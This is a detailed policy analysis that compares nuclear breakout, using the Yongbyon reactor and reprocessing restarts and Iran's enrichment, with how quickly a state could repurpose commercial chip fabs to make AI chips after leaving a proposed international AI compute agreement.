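# Why restarting nuclear sites differs from repurposing commercial chip fabs

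## Nuclear freezes, proposed chip agreements and what breakout means

Arms control agreements often leave dangerous facilities in place. A state agrees to stop a reactor, or to run an enrichment plant only within set limits, and inspectors check that it does. The state keeps the buildings, the machines and most of the trained staff, so if it later leaves the agreement, it already has much of what it needs for the work it had promised not to do. Arms controllers call leaving an agreement to do this work *breakout*, and the time it takes *breakout time*.

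Researchers have recently proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence. Large AI systems train and run on specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of these chips, so a treaty that tracks chips and chip factories (*fabs*) could hold AI development below an agreed level. No such treaty exists, so no past case shows how soon a state that owns fabs could leave one and get the computing power the treaty had denied it. There are nuclear cases, such as North Korea's restart of its frozen reactor at Yongbyon, but whether they are useful here depends on the steps between the plant and a finished result, which differ a good deal between uranium and silicon.

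### Two routes to a bomb's worth of material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, this is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (U-235), and each requires a different set of plants to make.

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent U-235, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) explains. Nearly all the rest is the heavier U-238. To enrich uranium, which means raising its share of U-235, operators turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it through rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, each of which separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones a little further. Power reactors typically burn uranium with less than 5 per cent U-235, research reactors can use 20 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent,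 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 5 per cent, when it is fit for a power station. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235 and 993 are U-238. Ignoring losses, an operator has to remove about 860 of the U-238 atoms to reach 5 per cent, about 965 to reach 20 per cent, and all but one to reach 90 per cent. This is why the Congressional Research Service treats the time needed to produce a weapon's worth of uranium as depending on the size and enrichment level of a state's starting stock, as well as on its enrichment capacity.

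Plutonium forms in a running reactor when some of the U-238 in the uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Operators remove the spent fuel, let it cool, and then reprocess it, which means dissolving it and chemically separating the plutonium. A state on this route needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, unless it already has stored spent fuel, which it can reprocess without restarting the reactor.

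For either material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, plans around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the current values, which are 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. These values allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, so they are not the smallest amounts that could explode.

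Under a freeze, a state stops its plants and leaves them intact. The 2015 nuclear deal instead let Iran keep enriching uranium, within caps on its declared enrichment capacity and on its stock, which could not exceed 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent. The Congressional Research Service reports that, under those caps, Iran's declared plants would have needed at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, and that the deal would have preserved that margin for at least ten years. From July 2019, IAEA inspectors found that Iran was exceeding the caps, and the Congressional Research Service (2022) reports that the growth of the enrichment programme shortened the time Iran would need.

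US estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb include both the time to produce the uranium and the time to complete an implosion device, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes the uranium until it sustains a chain reaction (Congressional Research Service, 2022). People who quote a "breakout time" for Iran usually mean only the time to produce the uranium.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

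AI *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, takes a longer series of steps to produce. Engineers design a processor for a particular process node, a generation of chipmaking technology such as "7 nanometre" (lower numbers are more advanced). Specialists turn the design into masks, plates that carry the circuit pattern layer by layer. Inside the fab, lithography machines project the patterns onto silicon discs called wafers, and other machines deposit and etch material between exposures. The finished wafer holds many copies of the processor, which the manufacturer cuts into single *dies* and tests. The share that works is the *yield*.

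A working die is only part of an AI chip. Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes as several memory dies stacked vertically so that data can reach the processor fast enough. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory market. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) sends every Blackwell die made in Arizona roughly 7,000 miles to Taiwan, because all its capacity for this kind of packaging is there. The packaged chips then go into servers, which need a data centre with power, cooling and fast networking.

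An enrichment or reprocessing plant is close to the end of the production chain for bomb material. Its output still needs conversion and shaping, but this doesn't require a second industry of the same size. A fab is in the middle of its production chain, and the wafers it makes must still go through at least two more industries.

Unlike a frozen reactor, a fab may already be running, fully staffed, on a permitted product when a state leaves a chip agreement. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and CNAS notes that smartphones and other products have historically used far more of its advanced wafers than AI has. A state with a running fab would be *repurposing* it, which means switching a working facility from a permitted product to a forbidden or unmonitored one. A frozen reactor needs a *restart*, which means bringing a stopped facility back into operation,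 and so would a shut fab. A state with no fab would have to build one, which by CNAS's figures takes two to four years and sometimes longer.

### Defining breakout time

Because the two routes end in such different places, one phrase cannot safely cover both. Three terms keep the cases apart.

| Term | Measured from | Measured to |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear breakout time | The state's decision to break out | Enough weapon-usable material for one bomb |
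| Semiconductor breakout time | The state's withdrawal from the agreement | Newly made chips supply a stated amount of usable, unmonitored compute |
| Compute breakout time | The state's withdrawal from the agreement | The state has that amount of unmonitored compute from any source, including chips it already holds |

The words "a stated amount" matter a great deal here because compute has no natural unit comparable to the bomb in nuclear planning. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the example of 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. This cluster would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which they propose that inspectors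 start monitoring a training run. It would take two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which they would ban the run outright. If speed grew in proportion to the number of chips, 1,600 of them would cross the banned level in about a week, and 16,000 would do a run a hundred times larger in about 73 days. Real clusters lose some of that speed, but the number of chips still makes a large difference. A fab that needs months to supply 160,000 chips may need only a small part of one production run to supply 1,600, so a semiconductor breakout time means very little without a stated quantity.

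Comparing nuclear and semiconductor breakout times can also mislead because only the nuclear measure includes existing stockpiles. Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, for example, shortens its estimated nuclear breakout time. Semiconductor breakout time leaves out the closest equivalent, the AI chips already in the state's data centres. Compute breakout time includes those chips, so it is a better comparison in that respect. For a state with large data centres on its own soil, it could be as short as the time it takes to expel inspectors.

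Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, use the phrase in yet another sense. In a note on consolidating chips, they describe breakout as a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. In a later note on monitoring, they define "breakout time" as the time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence to when it succeeds. That includes the time needed to obtain chips, run training and finish any remaining research. Breakout time can also shrink while every fab is idle. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, the same 16,000 chips could train an AI to that level in a third of the time a year later.

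### What the proposals would do with fabs

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed of the proposals on chipmaking. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Fabs would keep working, but under Article VI, inspectors from a Coalition Technical Body would follow AI chips from fabrication, including HBM production, through packaging and testing to installation in a declared data centre. Any production the inspectors could not track would stop until they could track it (VI.2).

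Scher and colleagues would control sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of AI chips. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval. Equipment sales would need the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement (VI.4). They reason that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a production line keeps making more. They worry in particular about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain under the agreement's protection and then withdraws. To reduce that risk, the Council could also cap annual production of AI chips, so that members could replace worn-out chips and expand modestly without building up the means for a quick exit (VI.7).

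The Iran deal restricted enrichment capacity, while a cap on AI chips would restrict output. A commercial fab that reached its quota could use its remaining capacity to make phone processors. The cap would hold down the stock of AI chips, which lengthens compute breakout time, but it would do much less to limit the number of advanced wafers a state could switch to AI chips on the day it left the agreement. It might limit capacity more for HBM and advanced packaging, because AI chips use a larger share of that capacity and a low quota would give companies less reason to build more.

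Article VI leaves trade between members in machines for non-AI advanced chips unrestricted, yet the same lithography tool can print a phone processor or an AI processor. The effect of the rule would depend largely on an annex, still unwritten, listing which machines count as AI equipment. In VI.3, a "repurposed" fab is one that has stopped making AI chips, and monitoring ends if the inspectors are satisfied. A fab that had only changed products might then be unmonitored and able to switch back quickly. The inspectors could, however, withhold approval until the relevant machines were removed.

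A member that follows the withdrawal rules should have little chance of breakout in the ordinary sense. Article XV would require it to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some states might not comply, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons program despite sanctions. The main concern is a government that withdraws but keeps its fabs and dares the other members to act.

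The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a quite different plan. In its "Plan A" scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* stresses that America makes only good choices in it. Plan A slows improvements in algorithms but lets monitored compute grow, so fabs would be busier than they are now.

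That growth is the weak point if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the compute built up during the deal would make a race to superintelligence after a collapse much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. A faster race makes little difference to someone who already thought extinction 99 per cent likely without the plan, but it is much worse for someone who put the risk at 10 per cent and expected compute shortages to keep progress slow. The remedy under discussion is called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" and, as the name implies, each side would stand to lose its chips if the deal broke down. If that worked, a state that left the deal would have to rely on its fabs for new chips, so semiconductor breakout time would matter. If it failed, the state would start with so many chips that new production would add little for some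 time.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred to reverse the plan by heavily restricting the supply of compute, so that algorithms would improve more slowly. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The AI researcher David Krueger goes further and proposes dismantling the supply chain for AI compute. Governments would get rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them, buy out the companies, and pay owners to hand in unaccounted-for chips. His argument depends on the supply chain being concentrated in a few companies and countries. TSMC leads in making the chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and most of the other critical firms are in the United States or allied countries. Krueger accepts that the plan becomes less effective each year as the technology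 spreads, and that it might require governments to monitor former industry workers.

Dismantling offers the longest breakout times of the three. Scher and colleagues considered something close to it and guessed that a country might then need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure, though they give no calculation. They decided against it because chips have large benefits in permitted uses, the right to keep using them gives states a reason to join, and the group believes inspection can work. Krueger's version also leaves open how chips would be made for the phones and laptops he expects people to keep buying. If older fabs keep running for that purpose, a state that breaks the agreement can still repurpose one, though it would get worse AI chips, and fewer of them for the same effort.

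### The quarrel over the nuclear analogy

All of these plans borrow to some degree from nuclear arms control, and that borrowing is disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some propose an inspectorate like the IAEA. Others adapt nuclear deterrence, as in "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back because each could wreck the other's AI infrastructure. A sizeable group treats advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the physical input that inspectors can find and count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys proposals that include a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

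*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, with most of its uses far from any weapon, and that it lacks an input governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Chips come closest, according to the commentary, but smugglers have moved NVIDIA's best products into China in quantity, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Ansari, by contrast, lists excludability among the properties that make compute governable, since export controls and licences can restrict who gets advanced chips. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ansari also expects the concentration of chipmaking to fade, perhaps within the same few years that engineers would need to develop and spread tamper-resistant monitoring hardware. Smuggling also mainly affects compute breakout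 time. A state that plans to make its own chips cares more about whether foreigners can withhold machines and parts, which does not depend on a few thousand smuggled processors.

The critics' best argument, at least about speed, is that nuclear weapons and AI give a state different kinds of advantage. According to AI Frontiers, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The date when a state will have enough material for its first bomb is therefore a useful measure for nuclear planners. The first working AI chip from a repurposed line matters very little, and the ten-thousandth may or may not matter, depending on what everyone else has. The commentary makes one exception, for a superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting lead. Scher and colleagues want to prevent exactly that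 outcome, which partly explains why they find the nuclear precedent more fitting than the critics do.

Hatz defends the analogy as useful even if the two technologies differ. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, and it makes drastic proposals thinkable because serious people once made them. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. The critics' list of differences is accurate, but it doesn't undermine these uses, because researchers can learn as much from differences between the two fields as from similarities.

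Hatz distinguishes loose uses of the nuclear analogy from the direct transfer of a policy, which requires close similarity. Using a reactor's restart time to estimate how quickly a fab could be repurposed also requires close similarity. A frozen reactor that restarted within months is evidence about fabs only to the extent that the same factors set the pace in both: the condition of the idle plant, the stored material, the help a state needs from abroad and the work that remains once the plant is running.

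## How quickly frozen nuclear sites have been restarted

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea shut down a small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, along with the plant that made the reactor's fuel and a reprocessing plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It also stopped building two larger reactors. In exchange, the United States promised two reactors less suited to bomb-making and 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to watch the idle plants, and the freeze lasted eight years.

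North Korea unloaded the reactor's spent fuel in the spring of 1994, shortly before the freeze. Moon (2003), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, puts the number of rods at 8,017. American and North Korean teams packed them into 400 steel canisters, finishing in June 2000, according to Hecker's *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004). The canisters then sat under IAEA seal in a pond beside the reactor. They held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium according to Hecker, and 27 to 29 according to Albright and Brannan (2006), in *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006*. Either figure is at least three times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb.

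When North Korea ended the freeze in December 2002, it had two possible sources of plutonium: the old rods in the pond and any new fuel it could irradiate in the reactor. Restarting the reactor took weeks, but getting new plutonium out of it took more than two years. Reprocessing the old rods, which did not depend on the reactor, took months.

### Restarting the reactor

On 12 December 2002, a month after a US-led consortium suspended the oil shipments, North Korea wrote to tell the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. Inspectors stayed on site for another two and a half weeks, so this period is unusually well documented. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that by 21 December North Korean staff had cut most of the seals at the reactor. They cut the seals at the spent fuel pond on the 22nd, at the fuel plant on the 23rd, and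 at the reprocessing plant on the 23rd and 24th. They told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months.

By 26 December North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). A full load is about 8,000. Wolfsthal's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) cites a press report that North Korea had loaded 2,000. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January, according to Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. Preparations had been under way for four weeks by then, so counting from the formal withdrawal would make the restart look faster than it was.

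From January, the evidence consists of statements and pictures taken from a distance. North Korea announced on 6 February that the reactor was running. The US State Department confirmed a restart on 27 February, after reports of a plume over the site. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Restarts Reactor At Nuclear Plant* (2003) notes that the IAEA could not verify this without inspectors on the ground. Hecker, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, toured Yongbyon with an unofficial American delegation on 8 January 2004 and saw the reactor running. The staff told him they had restarted it in February 2003. The restart therefore took 8 weeks from the letter of 12 December by North Korea's date, or 11 weeks by the US date.

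*North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2003) reports that American officials expected North Korea to need 12 to 18 months to restart its reactor. They thought a reactor closed for so long would have problems with engineering, safety and crew readiness. The restart took no more than a quarter of that time, which was close to North Korea's own forecast.

Yongbyon's reactor could restart quickly partly because the freeze had allowed maintenance and partly because the site already had fuel. Hecker and Liou, in *Dangerous Dealings*, report the Yongbyon director's account that in 1994 the site had two complete loads of finished fuel rods and part of a third. One complete load went into the reactor in February 2003 and the other in June 2005. Some of the fuel plant's equipment had corroded and collapsed during the freeze, and the plant was still under repair in late 2006, though North Korea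 had told Hecker in 2004 that it was in no hurry to make more fuel. Without the rods left over from 1994, the restart would have had to wait until the plant could make fuel again.

The eight-year freeze did little harm to the working reactor, which had fuel in store, but a great deal to the smaller of the two unfinished reactors, which was also at Yongbyon. North Korea said that this reactor had been within a year of completion when work stopped in 1994. Ten years later Hecker found cracked concrete and a heavily corroded exhaust tower, and judged that the reactor was now much more than a year from completion. Albright and Brannan saw no substantial construction in a satellite image from May 2006.

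### Reprocessing the old rods

To recover the plutonium from the fuel rods in the pond, workers had to open the canisters, take out the rods and truck them a short distance to the Radiochemical Laboratory. There they would strip off the metal cladding, reprocess the fuel and turn the plutonium into metal.

Forecasts of how long this would take varied widely. Wolfsthal estimated that emptying the canisters alone could take 40 to 200 days. The low figure assumed that all four of the site's canning stations were working, but two were in poor shape and North Korean technicians had never used a third efficiently. Squassoni estimated five to ten months for the whole job, including preparing the plant and shaping a weapon. IAEA officials thought that North Korea might need two years to separate 25 kilograms of plutonium. They had some reason for doubt, because the plant had done little beyond a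 trial run in 1990, when it lost almost 30 per cent of the plutonium to waste. Wolfsthal says that nobody maintained the plant during the freeze, but Squassoni cites reports of maintenance in 2002.

Staff at the North Korean plant told Hecker that they had reprocessed all the rods in one continuous campaign of five and a half months, from mid-January to the end of June 2003, working four six-hour shifts a day. They gave the plant's capacity as 375 kilograms of uranium a day. At that rate, the 50 tonnes of fuel would take 133 days. The campaign lasted about 166 days, so the plant would have had to run at full capacity about four days in every five. That is demanding for an old-fashioned plant on its first large job, but possible. *Is North Korea's reprocessing facility operating?* (Zhang, 2009) puts the same campaign at under four months, which would have required more than 400 kilograms a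 day, above the capacity the staff claimed.

The starting date is doubtful. GlobalSecurity.org's *Yongbyon (Nyongbyon) Radiochemical Laboratory* describes commercial satellite images from 15 and 28 January that showed smoke from the coal-fired plant that supplies the laboratory with steam. Images taken a week later suggested that the plant had stopped running. GlobalSecurity.org took this as a sign that North Korea was testing the system and had not begun reprocessing, which is hard to reconcile with a continuous campaign from mid-January.

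North Korea's statements in the spring were inconsistent. On 17 April officials announced that they were successfully reprocessing, and a week later they softened the wording. At talks in Beijing that month they said they had nearly finished, but US intelligence sources had no information that any reprocessing had taken place, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2003). In July North Korea told American officials that it had finished on 30 June. The state news agency published the same claim in October (KCNA, 2003).

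Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to contain. Squassoni reports that early tests for it were inconclusive and later ones suggested some reprocessing. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2003) pointed out that detecting the gas would not show how many rods North Korea had processed or how much plutonium it had extracted.

The best outside evidence is Hecker's visit. He saw that many of the canisters in the pond were open or missing. When he worried that others were still closed, his hosts let him choose one at random and opened it under water, and it was empty. He concluded that the rods were gone, and thought it unlikely that they had been moved to another store because of the danger to health. He found the reprocessing plant in good repair and its engineers competent, but could not confirm that it had run in the first half of 2003. His hosts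 also showed him a jar that they said contained plutonium metal from the campaign. It was warm and radioactive, but he had no instruments that could identify the contents. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the rods left the pond within about 55 weeks after its seals were cut, but the claim that reprocessing finished by the end of June comes from North Korea and Hecker could not confirm it.

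Although the dates are disputed, estimates of the yield are fairly close. Albright and Brannan estimate 20 to 28 kilograms, with the low figure applying if North Korea left some rods unprocessed and the high one if it processed them all with small losses. They assume 4 to 5 kilograms per weapon, so this would be enough for four to seven weapons. Hecker and Liou estimate about 25 kilograms.

However, nuclear breakout time runs only until there is enough material for one bomb, so the length of the whole campaign overstates it. If the plant started in mid-January, as North Korea says, and separated plutonium at an even rate, it would have had its first 8 kilograms in March 2003, 12 to 14 weeks after the letter to the IAEA. That is close to the fastest case, because a plant tends to lose more material when it is starting up and the January images point to a later start.

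### Waiting for new plutonium

The restarted reactor contributed nothing to this first batch. It makes about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year (Albright and Brannan give a range of 5 to 7). If it started on 6 February 2003, it had made less than 2.5 kilograms by the end of June, all of it still inside the core. The first material came from fuel that North Korea had irradiated before the freeze and stored. Similarly, a state leaving a chip agreement might begin with the AI chips it already has.

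The reactor makes 5 to 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, so it needs 14 to 19 months to make 8 kilograms. The fuel must then cool for about five or six months before reprocessing is safe. A state starting with fresh fuel and no stored rods would need around two years, or somewhat more than a year if it could build a bomb with 4 or 5 kilograms.

North Korea took longer because it did not urgently need the new fuel. Satellite images show a steam plume above the reactor's cooling tower in January 2005, none in April or June, and a plume again in September. Albright and Brannan conclude that the operators shut the reactor down in April, probably to unload it, when the core held 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium. The Yongbyon leadership later told Hecker that they had reprocessed this fuel in the summer of 2005, and Hecker and Liou estimate that it yielded 12 to 14 kilograms. In mid-2006, without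 confirmation of the reprocessing, Albright and Brannan put the amount separated from this fuel at between 0 and 15 kilograms.

By Hecker and Liou's dates, the first new plutonium came about two and a half years after the freeze ended. Squassoni had expected a longer wait, with reprocessing starting in August 2006, because she assumed the operators would leave the fuel in the reactor for three years, but they removed it after two.

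North Korea's accounts broadly fit these estimates. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, reports that North Korea eventually declared 37 kilograms of plutonium in total, and Hecker and Liou's figures for the two campaigns add up to 37 to 39 kilograms. An earlier press report, which Albright, Brannan and Shire discuss in *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (2008), had put the declared amount at about 30 kilograms. By Hecker and Liou's figures, about two thirds of the plutonium from the two campaigns came from the rods in the pond.

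### Later restarts at Yongbyon

North Korea has since stopped and restarted parts of the site more than once. Under a 2007 agreement, its technicians began disabling the plants. At the Radiochemical Laboratory, they cut two of the four steam lines and removed the drives from the machines that cut up fuel rods. US officials said North Korea would need at least a year to reverse all the steps once they were complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*.

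North Korea stopped disabling its nuclear facilities in August 2008, with 8 of the 11 steps done. On 24 September it told the IAEA that it would bring nuclear material into the reprocessing plant within a week, as UN News reported in *DPR Korea*. Zhang says technicians had restored the plant's severed cables and disabled equipment in two to three weeks.

North Korea claimed an even faster restart in 2009. On 14 April it declared that it would reverse the disablement, and on 24 April it said that it had begun reprocessing. Analysts had generally assumed that this would take two to four months. *North Korean Plutonium* (Pollack, 2009) quotes a statement that the country had processed another 8,000 rods by the end of August.

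Zhang finds the ten days credible. The staff at Yongbyon repair equipment by hand inside the shielded cells, work around the clock and accept risks that Western operators would not. A satellite image from 26 May showed no steam or smoke, but Zhang argues that separation needs little steam and releases invisible gases. Zhang adds that North Korea had no reason to lie. This argument is weak, because Zhang also says that a larger stock of plutonium would bring North Korea more compensation in negotiations, which is a reason to exaggerate. Pollack does not know whether the claims are accurate. The ten days are best treated as a possible minimum for a plant that had been out of action for months but still had its parts and crew.

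A more recent restart was slow for reasons mostly unrelated to engineering. North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor in December 2018, and the IAEA saw signs of renewed operation in July 2021. In *What the Restarting of North Korea's Yongbyon Reactor Means* (2021), Panda argues that the political conditions for a restart were in place by mid-2019 and that floods and the pandemic then probably delayed it. While the reactor was idle, the steam plant at the Radiochemical Laboratory ran for five months, so North Korea may have reprocessed a full load of spent fuel.

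### Iran's running plants

Iran never had to restart its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, because the 2015 nuclear deal let the plant keep running. On 1 July 2019, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had passed the deal's limit, and a week later they confirmed that Iran was enriching above the permitted level. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent at its smaller plant, Fordow, on 4 January 2021, 18 months after the first breach. It reached 60 per cent at Natanz in April 2021, 21 months after that breach.

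Iran spent very little of that time on technical work. It announced on 13 April 2021 that it would enrich to 60 per cent, and inspectors verified on 17 April that it had begun. It already had working centrifuges and partly enriched uranium to feed into them, so it needed only to rearrange how the uranium flowed through them. The months in between went on bargaining, as Iran exceeded the limits in stages, at first roughly every 60 days, to press the other parties for relief from sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025, and that November the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

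### The intervals compared

The sample is tiny, with cases from only two countries and most of them from one small complex. Both governments also chose their own pace. North Korea moved quickly in early 2003 and slowly after 2019, while Iran took 21 months to complete a change that its engineers could make in days. Each interval in the table is therefore evidence that a state could move that fast, but it might have been able to move faster. The three Yongbyon intervals are counted from the letter of 12 December 2002.

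| Step | Start | End | Interval | Evidence for the end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor restarted | 12 December 2002 | 6 or 27 February 2003 | 8 or 11 weeks | North Korean statement (6th); US confirmation (27th) |
| First 8 kg of plutonium from stored rods | 12 December 2002 | March 2003 | 12 to 14 weeks | Calculation from North Korean dates |
| All stored rods reprocessed (20 to 28 kg) | 12 December 2002 | End of June 2003 | 6½ months | North Korean statement; Hecker saw the pond empty in January 2004 |
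| New plutonium from the restarted reactor (12 to 14 kg) | 12 December 2002 | Summer 2005 | About 2½ years | North Korean statement; satellite images of the shutdown |
| Disabled reprocessing plant restarted | 14 April 2009 | 24 April 2009 | 10 days | North Korean statement only |
| Iran, from first breach to 60 per cent | 1 July 2019 | 17 April 2021 | 21 months | IAEA inspectors |
| Iran, from announcing 60 per cent to producing it | 13 April 2021 | 17 April 2021 | 4 days | IAEA inspectors |

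## Switching a running fab to AI chips

North Korea had to fuel and start an idle reactor before it could make new plutonium, whereas a commercial fab that makes phone chips is already running. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* explains that a fab's machines cost so much that owners typically run them around the clock. When a state leaves a chip agreement, trained staff will be on shift and the machines will already be tuned.

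A busy fab has little spare capacity, however. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. A state whose fabs were that full would have to divert wafers from another product to make more AI chips. The AI chips would need their own design, masks and tests, and their wafers would then have to pass through the whole fab. That takes months, or even years if the fab has never made anything similar.

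### The steps in changing a product

Engineers first need a chip design that suits the fab's process, meaning its sequence of manufacturing steps and its rules for how small and how close together features can be. A design for a TSMC line won't work on an SMIC line, even if both companies call their process "7 nanometre". Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs Kirin phone processors and Ascend AI chips, faced this problem after US export controls cut it off from TSMC in late 2020. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, recount that it returned with its own phone processor, made by SMIC, in late 2023. Design work accounted for only part of those three years, because SMIC was still developing the process for some of that time. Companies seldom publish design times, but a common rule of thumb is one to three years for a large new processor.

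The next step is to make the masks. An advanced chip needs dozens, and a set takes roughly one to three months to make, which is again a rule of thumb. The fab then runs test wafers, which go through the same steps as production wafers and so take about as long, unless the fab moves them to the front of every queue. If the finished chips have a fault, engineers correct some of the masks and run more wafers.

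During qualification, the next step, the maker checks that the chips are reliable and that enough of them work, and customers test samples. Huawei's Ascend 950PR gives some idea of how long this takes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that customers received samples in January 2026 and that Huawei expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, at least five months later. The research group Epoch AI puts the chip in mass production in the first quarter, so qualification did not take up all of that time. Huawei had evidently started production wafers while customers were still testing samples.

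The last delay is the cycle time, which runs from starting a wafer to having a packaged chip. According to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, this takes about eight months for an Ascend processor made at SMIC, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC.

Part of the difference probably comes from SMIC's lack of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It has to pattern its finest features repeatedly with older machines. Ahmad and Wagner found that its newest process, N+3, needs quadruple patterning on a layer where TSMC's comparable process needs only double patterning. Fab size may also matter. American Affairs reports that TSMC describes cycle times as long in its smallest fabs and short in its largest.

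Eight months is an average for a crowded line, not a physical minimum. Wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines, and a government could order a fab to process AI wafers first. This would speed up the first batch and delay everything else. It would help less if the whole line made AI chips, because the AI wafers would then be waiting behind each other.

A state could do most of the earlier work before it withdrew. Designers work on computers, away from fab inspectors, and masks are small and easy to store. Test wafers are harder to hide because they need a real production line, but the state could present them as a permitted product if the agreement allowed some AI chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow monitored production of AI chips, so members could legally complete the design, masks and qualification. The state could not complete the production cycle in advance, because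 it would have to start the forbidden wafers while inspectors were still in the building.

### Three kinds of production line

If a line already makes AI chips under monitoring, the state doesn't have to change the product. It only has to stop inspectors from following the chips to declared data centres. It would also have the wafers already in production. If the line started 7,000 wafers a month and each took six months to make, about 42,000 would be in the fab on the day of withdrawal, and the line would finish more than 200 every day. Slow production therefore delays a state that is only beginning to make AI chips, but gives a state that already makes them a larger reserve of unfinished wafers.

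A phone-chip line at the same node has no reserve of partly finished wafers that can become AI chips. The first layers on a wafer form its transistors, and once the fab has laid them out for a phone processor, it can't turn them into an AI processor. The AI chips have to start on blank wafers. The fab can still finish the phone wafers already in production, so phone chips would keep coming out for months after the switch.

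How long a state waits for AI chips from a running fab depends mainly on whether a proven AI chip design already exists for the fab's process. If one does, the state waits for one production cycle. If the design is finished but nobody has made the chip, the state must also wait for masks and a test run. It could save most of the test run's time by starting production wafers before the results came back, but it would risk filling the fab with chips that don't work. Commercial firms sometimes take this risk, and a government in a race might take it more readily.

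A fab at an older node also needs new machines and a new process. The consultancy TechInsights estimates that SMIC took two years to get from 14 nanometres to 7, TSMC took three years to get there from 16, and Samsung took five, according to eeNews Europe. For SMIC and TSMC, the table shows these times plus one production cycle. Its other figures are sums of the step times above and assume that the first design works.

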